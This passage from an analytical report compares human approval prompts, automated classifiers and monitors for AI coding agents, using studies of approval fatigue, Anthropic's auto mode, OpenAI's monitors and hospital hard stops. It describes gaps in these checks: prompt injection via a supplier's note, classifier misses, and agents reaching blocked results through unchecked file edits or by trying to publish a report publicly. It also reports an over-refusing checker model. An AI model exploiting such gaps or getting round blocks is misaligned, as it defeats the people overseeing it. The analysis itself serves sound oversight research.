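The testers did worse as prompts piled up. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, so late commands may have gone mostly to testers who had clicked through prompts quickly from the start. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), an observational study of people reviewing AI-written code, also points to fatigue, since reviewers' approval rose while their commenting fell by 28 per cent.

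These testers formally had a complete veto over the command, but about six in seven of them let it through, much like the hypothetical reviewer who approves two thousand requests a day.

The testers could also have added little to the classifier. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that it allowed. If either could have stopped a command, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. A reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, independently of the classifier, would have caught about 16 of the 116 it missed. The testers caught six, so people and the classifier may tend to miss some of the same commands, though the numbers are small.

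### What paid testers can show

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own code at risk. They might be far more careful with their employer's customer records than with a worthless test file. But they knew that somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more alert, although they didn't know which behaviour mattered. The 13.6 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often engineers would protect a live database, but it is good evidence that an approval prompt can fail badly even when the danger is plain to anyone who reads it.

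Part of the gap between people and software may come from motivation. Paid testers may check commands less thoroughly in a pretend project than in a real one, while a classifier checks both the same way.

Anthropic was also testing its own product. It published the results in its announcement that auto mode would become the default for most of its subscribers, which also promotes the longer uninterrupted work that auto mode allows. Before publication, Cat Wu of Anthropic had said that for the main categories of risk "the risks are far lower than the average human reviewer", as quoted by Willison. An outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which helps, but Anthropic does not list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge whether they favored its classifier.

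Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for this experiment, which is the most serious gap. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent. The 89 per cent alone doesn't show whether the block was worth having, because that also depends on the actual classifier's error rates on real work.

Most commands are also less clear-cut than the planted ones. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged which of 125 agent actions were risky, and their agreement scored 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. With that much disagreement, some "misses" are differences of opinion about what counts as risky.

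### The same power with better information

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless by themselves. In its example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent follows hidden instructions in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoices into a file. It then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a person who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

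The researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media and divided them among four versions of the approval screen. Each volunteer judged six unsafe requests and six harmless ones, and all had the same power to refuse.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
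| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better information more than halved the unsafe approvals, but it also made people refuse slightly more harmless requests. If 5 per cent of requests are unsafe, as in the earlier example about releases, then for every 1,000 requests, reviewers using the last screen would refuse about 15 more unsafe ones and about 55 more harmless ones than reviewers using the first. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, the last screen would be worthwhile if approving an unsafe request did more than about 3.6 times as much harm as refusing a safe one.

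A reviewer's time would often be the bigger obstacle. At 33 seconds per decision, she can judge about 870 requests in an eight-hour day. If she received 2,000, she would have to skip more than half or go back to clicking through requests without judging them.

The study is small, and Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis. Half of the requests were unsafe, which may have made the volunteers more suspicious than people at work, where almost all requests are safe. The benefit of the final screen over the plain log is particularly uncertain. It was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with a plausible range from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all.

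In a separate test without volunteers, Hossain and colleagues let the software that supplied those facts block requests. For one agent, the share of runs that ended in an unsafe effect fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent, with a small loss of legitimate work. The software blocked a request if it found a violation or if its evidence was incomplete, a strict rule that people can't easily apply hundreds of times a day.

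### Prompts, rules and second thoughts

Asking less often might also reduce fatigue. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared two ways of doing this with a system that asked about every action. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's task required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond it, for example by buying travel insurance or reading the user's private messages.

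One group approved or refused each action, and blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach. A second group reviewed only the ten actions that an AI model picked out, and blocked 53.9 per cent. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and blocked only about 40 per cent.

The rules failed mainly because participants rarely used them to decide anything in advance. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which sent the decision back to the participant later, and only 16 were "never", which blocked a whole category from the start. When asked, participants in this group approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw.

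In the second group, the AI model flagged all seven overreach actions, but it could only refer them to a person, and people approved 46 per cent of them. If it had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 actions that the task required. Whether that would have been better depends on which three. Most people would rather buy an unwanted $12 insurance policy, for example, than miss their ride to the airport.

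Some of those approvals weren't mistakes. Yan classed a call to the airport to confirm a flight as overreach because nobody had asked for it, yet at least 84 per cent of the people asked in each group approved it. Only 21 per cent of the first group approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Participants were clearly reading the prompts, which were in everyday language and came in a session of about 11 minutes. This may be why they refused much more often than Anthropic's testers did.

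Yan assigned most participants at random but later recruited some only for the standing-rules group, so comparisons with that group are not fully randomised. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between standing rules and approving every action remained statistically significant, but the difference between standing rules and the AI referrals did not.

### When professionals can overrule the AI

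In these experiments, a person judges an action that an agent proposes. In hiring, lending and the courts, the AI more often advises and a professional decides. Article 14 of the EU AI Act relies for protection on the professional's right to overrule the AI.

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested that protection on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They then trained AI models to predict how well each person had done.

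Each professional chose one of these "applicants" from each of 12 pairs. A third had no AI advice, a third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

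The warning made no visible difference. Professionals followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as often as the fair one. Without AI advice, they had favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women.

Participants often overruled the AI. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues calculated that most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. Because they overruled it so often, they earned no more than participants who had no AI.

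The right to overrule the AI didn't improve earnings or prevent discrimination. It may have reduced discrimination, because requiring everyone to follow the generic AI would probably have favoured men more strongly. The experiment can't test this, since every participant was free to overrule. In its summary of the study, the EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission unit, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

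Under the cost model described earlier, overruling advice at random doesn't help. If a decision-maker is as likely to follow wrong advice as right advice, his results are an average of what he would get by always following it and by never following it, and an average can't beat the better of the two. Giving him the final say therefore helps only if he can tell good advice from bad at least some of the time.

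Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest why they struggled. They got no feedback on whether their choices or the AI's had turned out well, and they wanted more guidance on when to overrule it. They also saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had causal power but not enough epistemic access, and perhaps not enough will to intervene.

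The sums and small payments are very different from a real job or mortgage. A University of Washington experiment on hiring had a similar result. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without AI advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. Their choices reflected the bias in the advice. The researchers simulated the AI to control how biased it was, and here too participants could have ignored it.

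A randomized trial in the American courts is more favourable to the right to overrule. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) randomly chose the cases in which a judge saw a risk assessment tool's recommendations before deciding whether to impose cash bail. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but the judge made better decisions than either the tool itself or a large language model.

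Here a binding algorithm would have done more harm than one the judge could overrule. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the AI was better than most people at the task, and they lost money by overruling it. Both results are consistent with giving the final say to whoever is more often right.

Other evidence from the courts suggests that the advice often has little effect. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on judicial decisions, finds that AI tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits.

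Doctors can instead be too easily persuaded by an AI. The same work mentions a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. They were presumably free to reject the answer, but this did not fully protect their patients. The work recommends training overseers on cases where the AI is known to be wrong, and making sure their careers don't suffer when overrides slow them down.

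### A near-block on a drug combination

None of these experiments gave one group a warning and another a block. The best evidence for that comparison comes from hospitals, where software checks people instead of people checking AI.

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. In 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began a trial that randomly assigned 1,981 physicians and nurse practitioners to two groups. When prescribers in the control group tried to order both drugs for the same patient, a pharmacist warned them, which was the usual practice. In the other group, the software blocked the order. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls this a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could still lift the block by certifying that the patient needed both drugs.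 The researchers deliberately made lifting the block inconvenient.

The block changed far more decisions. Clinicians dropped the order after 57.2 per cent of alerts, compared with 13.5 per cent in the control group. (The researchers counted an order as dropped if the clinician did not repeat it within ten minutes, so a few of these successes may have been brief.)

After six months the university's ethics board ended the trial because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm. The board had at first refused to allow the trial because it thought the block was so obviously better that giving anyone the usual warning would be unethical.

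The numbers don't show that the board was right to stop. The block went off 194 times, and clinicians dropped 111 orders. At the control group's rate they would have dropped about 26, so the block led to roughly 85 more dropped orders. If one in 50 of those prevented a serious bleed (an invented figure), the block prevented fewer than two bleeds and delayed treatment for four patients. At one in five, it would have prevented 17 bleeds. A board that reviews individual cases will tend to see a block's harm more clearly than its benefit, because doctors can identify patients whose treatment was late but not those who would have bled.

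A second trial by the same team, *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), shows that requiring clinicians to respond to an alert is not enough. The trial tested alerts about prescribing warfarin together with a group of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. One group of clinicians received an ordinary on-screen alert that they could ignore, while the other had to respond to the alert before continuing.

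| Drug combination | What the clinician met | Orders dropped after an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin and painkillers | An alert that needed no response | 28% |
| Warfarin and painkillers | An alert that required a response | 25% |
| Warfarin and the antibiotic | A pharmacist's warning | 13.5% |
| Warfarin and the antibiotic | A block that was inconvenient to lift | 57.2% |

Requiring a response made no detectable difference among 1,963 clinicians. The two trials involved different drugs, so the rows are comparable only within each pair. The trials still suggest that the effort of lifting the block accounted for most of the effect in the first trial, and that a block clinicians can override with one click is little different from no block.

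### Later reviews of hospital alerts

Researchers at Yale later reviewed 32 articles on hard stops in hospital software. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that four of the studies compared hard stops with alerts that users could override by giving a reason. Hard stops worked better in three of them, and the two worked equally well in the fourth, which was on renewing orders for physical restraints.

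None of the four studies compared how many patients were harmed under each kind of alert, so the evidence that blocks change behaviour is much stronger than the evidence that they make patients safer. The early end of Strom's trial shows why this difference matters.

Some clinicians also found ways around the blocks. In one study, users avoided a form for recording the purpose of chemotherapy because it contained hard stops, and the hospital got no more records than before. In another, the researchers suspected that users were entering false data to avoid triggering the block. A false entry can be worse than an ignored warning, since the next doctor may believe it. Clinicians accepted blocks more readily where hospitals had involved them in the design, and one team thought its hard stops were popular because they were rare.

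*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, 58 of which reported better prescribing. Benefits were less common in the more carefully designed studies. Eight of the 13 randomised trials found one, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies, most of which compared prescribing before and after a hospital introduced an alert. Only about one study in six measured patient outcomes.

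Hospital results transfer imperfectly to AI. A doctor blocked by software may have information about the patient that the software lacks, whereas a blocked agent may have misunderstood its task. Blocking an agent may therefore stop fewer justified actions than blocking a doctor. But agents also look for ways around blocks, as the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion did, and they can try many more in an hour than a doctor can.

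### Power, attention and information

Only three of these comparisons concern the difference between advising and having the final say. In Strom's first trial, replacing a warning with a near-block made clinicians four times as likely to drop the order. Hossain and colleagues' software stopped most unsafe effects once it could block them. The bail study showed that a binding algorithm would have done worse than a judge with the final say.

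The other experiments kept participants' authority the same and varied something else. Anthropic's testers could refuse at any point in the session, but refused less than a third as often after 50 prompts. All of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers could refuse, and better information cut their unsafe approvals by more than half. The professionals in Italy and Germany could overrule either AI but lacked feedback on which choices turned out well.

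A block can help when people read a correct warning and carry on anyway, as many of Strom's control group may have done. More authority doesn't help a reviewer who approves a planted dangerous command, because she already has a veto. She needs fewer requests, clearer requests, or a classifier that screens them before she sees them.

None of the experiments here compared people who could only advise on an AI agent's actions with people who could veto them. A direct test would use one set of mostly harmless commands and randomly assign whether a reviewer's objection goes to the engineer as a flag or blocks the command until someone lifts the block. The researchers would have to count wrongly stopped work as well as missed dangers, and run the test for weeks, because reviewers are most attentive in their first hour.

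## What deployed approval prompts and automated monitors show

Companies that sell coding agents have records of how users review agents' commands in their daily work. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent prompts the user for approval before most commands and file changes, and the user can refuse any of them. In March 2026 users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August Anthropic put the figure at 97 per cent.

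Many users had given up their veto. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off, and 62 per cent of users had at some point either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June, almost half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed practically any command. People who face the prompts every day seem more willing to give up the decision permanently than Yan's volunteers, who mostly chose rules that returned the decision to them later.

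### What an approval rate can and can't prove

A 97 per cent approval rate doesn't prove inattention. If 3 per cent of the commands are unsafe, a perfect reviewer approves 97 per cent. A reviewer who refuses 3 per cent of prompts at random has the same approval rate but catches only about 3 per cent of the unsafe commands. To tell these two reviewers apart, Anthropic would need to know how many of the commands were unsafe, and it doesn't give that number. The test in which 1,053 paid testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands is better evidence of inattention.

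The rise from 93 to 97 per cent is also hard to interpret, because it could reflect fatigue or better models that propose fewer bad commands. People who switched the prompts off had probably been approving nearly everything, so losing them should have lowered the approval rate.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Anthropic treats this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than single commands, which is plausible because plans are in ordinary language and come up far less often. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, though, a user refuses a plan by choosing "No, keep planning" and telling Claude what to change, so many of the rejections may be ordinary requests for revision rather than signs of a bad plan. Reviewing plans also can't replace reviewing commands, as the earlier database example showed.

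### How auto mode decides

Auto mode gives a classifier the veto over each command. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Claude Code checks each proposed action in a fixed order:

1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to let arbitrary programs run, because dangerous commands could otherwise skip the classifier.
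2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without a check. Users can review these edits afterwards through version control, which keeps earlier copies.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, mainly shell commands and network requests.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't bias the classifier toward approval. It also withholds the results of earlier commands, because they might include hostile instructions from a file or web page.

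The second omission would matter in the database example because the classifier would receive the engineer's request to remove a test database and the agent's command, but not the settings file that misdirected the agent. The classifier could detect the mismatch if the command included a name such as "production", but not if it included only a numerical address.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is fast and gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. Actions that pass run immediately, and the rest go to a slower second stage, which receives the same material but reasons before it decides. Only the second stage can stop an action from running.

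The default rules block dozens of kinds of action, including sending sensitive data outside the company, deleting cloud files in bulk, changing production systems and overwriting the shared history of a project's code. Users can add limits in conversation, such as "don't push". Such a limit can disappear if Claude Code later shortens a long conversation and drops the message, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for any limit that must stay in force.

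After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. The user can lift many blocks, either from a list of recent ones or by sending a message that names both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, permission to "force-push" (overwrite shared history) is not enough unless the user names the branch. For a few actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

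If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. If nobody was present to answer them, Anthropic's original design ended the run. According to its current documentation, the agent now keeps working without the blocked action. The newer rule prevents a few false alarms from ending a long job, but it also lets an agent keep proposing dangerous actions. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

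### Anthropic's own error rates

Anthropic tested the two stages on three sets of actions before launch.

| Actions tested | Number | Error | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary actions | 10,000 | Safe action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases in which an agent went too far | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

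The slower stage removes about 95 per cent of the false alarms but roughly triples the misses. Anthropic calls the 17 per cent miss rate "the honest number", and it is the most relevant figure because the cases were real. It is also the least certain, since about nine misses in 52 cases is consistent with a true rate of about 9 to 30 per cent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every command carefully.

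Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 10,000 actions, the classifier would then stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones and block 40 safe ones. By the earlier cost model, this is better than no check if a dangerous action does more than about five times as much harm as a false block. That seems very likely, because a false block usually means one more attempt.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Between May and June 2026, it had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This favours auto mode, but users had chosen their own mode, and users of the two modes may do different work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions,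 so they don't give the rate of harm across all sessions.

How much a classifier adds depends on the agent it guards. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tested agents with hostile instructions hidden in material that they read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 per cent succeeded with permission checks off, so there was almost nothing left for auto mode to prevent. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, an automatic reviewer reduced successful attacks from 19 to about 6 per cent. (OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.)

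### Why independent tests found far more errors

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 requests to delete code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear out old files. Each request made the goal clear, but many left unclear which items the agent was allowed to touch. Auto mode let through 81 per cent of the actions that went beyond the user's authority, nearly five times Anthropic's figure.

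Part of the gap comes from actions that the classifier never checked. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file in the project folder, which auto mode allows. Such edits made up 93 of the 253 actions in the test. The full counts in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* imply that 51 of the 115 misses were file edits. A user who reviews changes afterwards might catch some of these, but only if the harm is still reversible.

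The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions that did reach it, missing 70 per cent of the unauthorised ones and blocking 32 per cent of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's results to the deliberately ambiguous tasks and don't regard the two sets of figures as contradictory.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) supports that explanation. The study repeated the test in November with newer versions of Claude Code and two rival products. Claude Code's classifier blocked 11 of 24 unauthorised actions (46 per cent) and 19 of 52 authorised ones (37 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance in so small a sample.

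Across the three products, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a limit that the user had never stated. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of project tickets. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include this limit. If the agent deletes a colleague's files, the colleague loses them, and a checker has no way to detect that the deletion was unauthorised.

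Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request specifying whose files, which environment and which project the agent could touch, and resubmitted the same actions.

| Product | Unauthorised actions allowed, before and after | Authorised actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

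(The starting figures differ a little from the original run because the checkers don't always give the same answer twice.) One added sentence therefore reduced both kinds of error, which changing a checker's strictness can't normally do. When the agents restarted the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs.

These results are probably the best case. The researchers wrote the added sentences from the answer key, so no limits were missing, whereas real users will forget some. Even with complete limits, a checker may lack the facts to apply them. A command to cancel a job may contain the job's number but not its owner. In a separate comparison across ten model settings, checkers given the rules but not the results of earlier commands missed 60 per cent of unauthorised cancellations, compared with 4 per cent when they also had those results. Withholding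 results, as Anthropic does, protects the classifier from hostile text but makes this kind of error more likely.

Using a more capable model as the checker reduced misses but increased false blocks. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's usual checker with Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from ten in 24 to one. But Opus refused all 197 requests to carry out the slower stage of the check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

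### What false blocks cost

The published rates imply very different numbers of interruptions.

| Test of Claude Code | Safe actions blocked | Expected in 10,000 safe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, employees' ordinary actions | 0.4% | 40 |
| Yang and colleagues, ambiguous tasks with limits added | 2% | 200 |
| Anthropic, fast stage alone | 8.5% | 850 |
| Yang and colleagues, banking and messaging tasks | 12% | 1,200 |
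| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 19.8% | 1,980 |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier checked | 31.9% | 3,190 |
| Yang and colleagues, ambiguous tasks | 37% | 3,700 |

Most false blocks take little of anyone's time because the agent finds another route. If one in ten needs three minutes of a person's attention, the 40 false blocks would take 12 minutes in total, and the 3,700 would take over 18 hours. Approving all 10,000 actions by hand, at five seconds each, would take about 14 hours. Auto mode therefore saves almost all the reviewer's time on ordinary work, but on very ambiguous work it could take more time than the prompts did.

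The limits on repeated blocks make this difference larger. If false blocks occur independently at a rate of 0.4 per cent, a session reaches the limit of 20 blocks after about 5,000 safe actions on average. At 37 per cent, it reaches the limit of three blocks in a row after about 30, and the user has to answer prompts again.

Gusto, a payroll company, reports that about 10 per cent of its sessions include a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But at a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, a session with 26 safe actions has a 10 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Without knowing how long Gusto's sessions are or how many blocks were correct, nobody can rule out that most were false alarms.

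Some blocks were clearly useful. In one session at Anthropic, Claude couldn't upload an internal report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

### OpenAI's monitors for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's monitor for Astra checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent has departed from the user's instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data or deleting something without permission. A similar system inside OpenAI pages staff, but for customers the monitor itself can stop the work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

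Auto mode checks a command before it runs, but OpenAI's monitor works alongside the agent, so safe work doesn't have to wait for a verdict. But OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that an action may finish before the monitor detects a problem, and that stopping a conversation doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If a deletion takes nine seconds, as in the Cursor case, a correct block may come too late.

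The same monitor has different powers in different products. The table combines OpenAI's technical documentation with *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, a help page for its users. An API lets other companies' software use a model.

| Where Astra is running | What happens after a detection | Can the work resume? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Codex, in most cases | The task pauses and the user can read an explanation | Yes, if the user approves and the product offers the option |
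| Some chats on mobile, or under an agreement that OpenAI keeps no data | The chat ends without a detailed explanation | No |
| Responses API, with a link between successive requests | The conversation stops with an error | Generally not |
| Responses API, without such a link | The customer can receive an alert | The work never stopped |
| Chat Completions API | Nothing, because this monitor doesn't cover it | Not applicable |

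The differences come mostly from technical limits and privacy commitments, not from how dangerous the work is. An agent deleting files through the Responses API might get only a flag, while one doing the same task in another product gets a block that nobody can lift. A company that builds its own product on Astra needs to know which arrangement it has and decide who will read the alerts.

OpenAI advises users who can resume a task to compare what the agent did with what they wanted, and to leave the task stopped if they can't tell whether it is safe to continue. This is a better default than a prompt whose easiest answer is yes, though a user with a deadline may still resume the task without checking.

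OpenAI's pre-launch warning about interruptions to legitimate work also covered long-running agents. A false stop would be especially annoying for users of these agents, since hours of unfinished work might depend on a conversation that can't resume. The system card describes the monitor's thresholds as conservative but gives no false alarm rate to compare with Anthropic's 0.4 per cent. It says monitoring Astra whenever it uses tools comes at "significant compute cost".

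Astra also has separate safeguards against users who want help with an attack. One pauses the answer if patterns inside the model suggest that it is about to write something harmful. Another check then either blocks the answer or lets it continue.

These safeguards also block much defensive work. Security teams often write a small demonstration attack to see whether a flaw is serious enough to fix first. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of such tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92 per cent with the permissions of Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders. Hugging Face's responders met a similar obstacle with other companies' models in July.

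### Filters for dangerous requests

Classifiers that screen conversations for help with weapons wrongly block far fewer conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system from Anthropic that increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals. The system also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced both figures in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their system flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic, down from 0.38 per cent. Much of the saving in computing comes from a two-stage design like auto mode's. A check that needs very little computing, and reuses calculations the model has already made, screens every exchange. Only suspicious exchanges go to a classifier that needs more. The system uses a fortieth of the computing of an earlier design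 by the same team. That design used about 50 per cent more than the kind of system it replaced, so the new one probably adds around 1 per cent to the computing needed to run the model.

The new system raised fewer false alarms, and in over 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, it also held up better than any other system that Cunningham and colleagues tested.

These filters' task is easier than that of auto mode's classifier. Very few conversations concern chemical or nuclear weapons, and those that do usually differ from ordinary ones in content. In auto mode, a command to delete a branch is identical whether the branch belongs to the user or a colleague, so the classifier has to determine who has the right to delete it.

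### Warning and braking in cars

No published results for these products compare the same monitor when it only flags actions and when it blocks them. Carmakers, however, have sold systems that only warn of a collision and systems that also brake. Jessica Cicchino of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared them in a 2017 study of police-reported crashes in 22 US states. Compared with the same models without either system, cars that only gave a warning ran into the vehicle ahead 27 per cent less often, and cars that also braked did so 50 per cent less often. For crashes with injuries, the reductions were 20 and 56 per cent. The systems were optional extras, so careful drivers may have been more likely to buy them, but this would probably affect the figures for both systems.

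Automatic braking also has false alarms, and a sudden stop in traffic can cause a crash. In February 2022 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of braking for no apparent reason, or roughly one complaint for every 6,000 cars. Six of the complaints alleged a collision with minor injuries. The rate of false braking is unknown, because many drivers never report it and the regulator had not confirmed every complaint.
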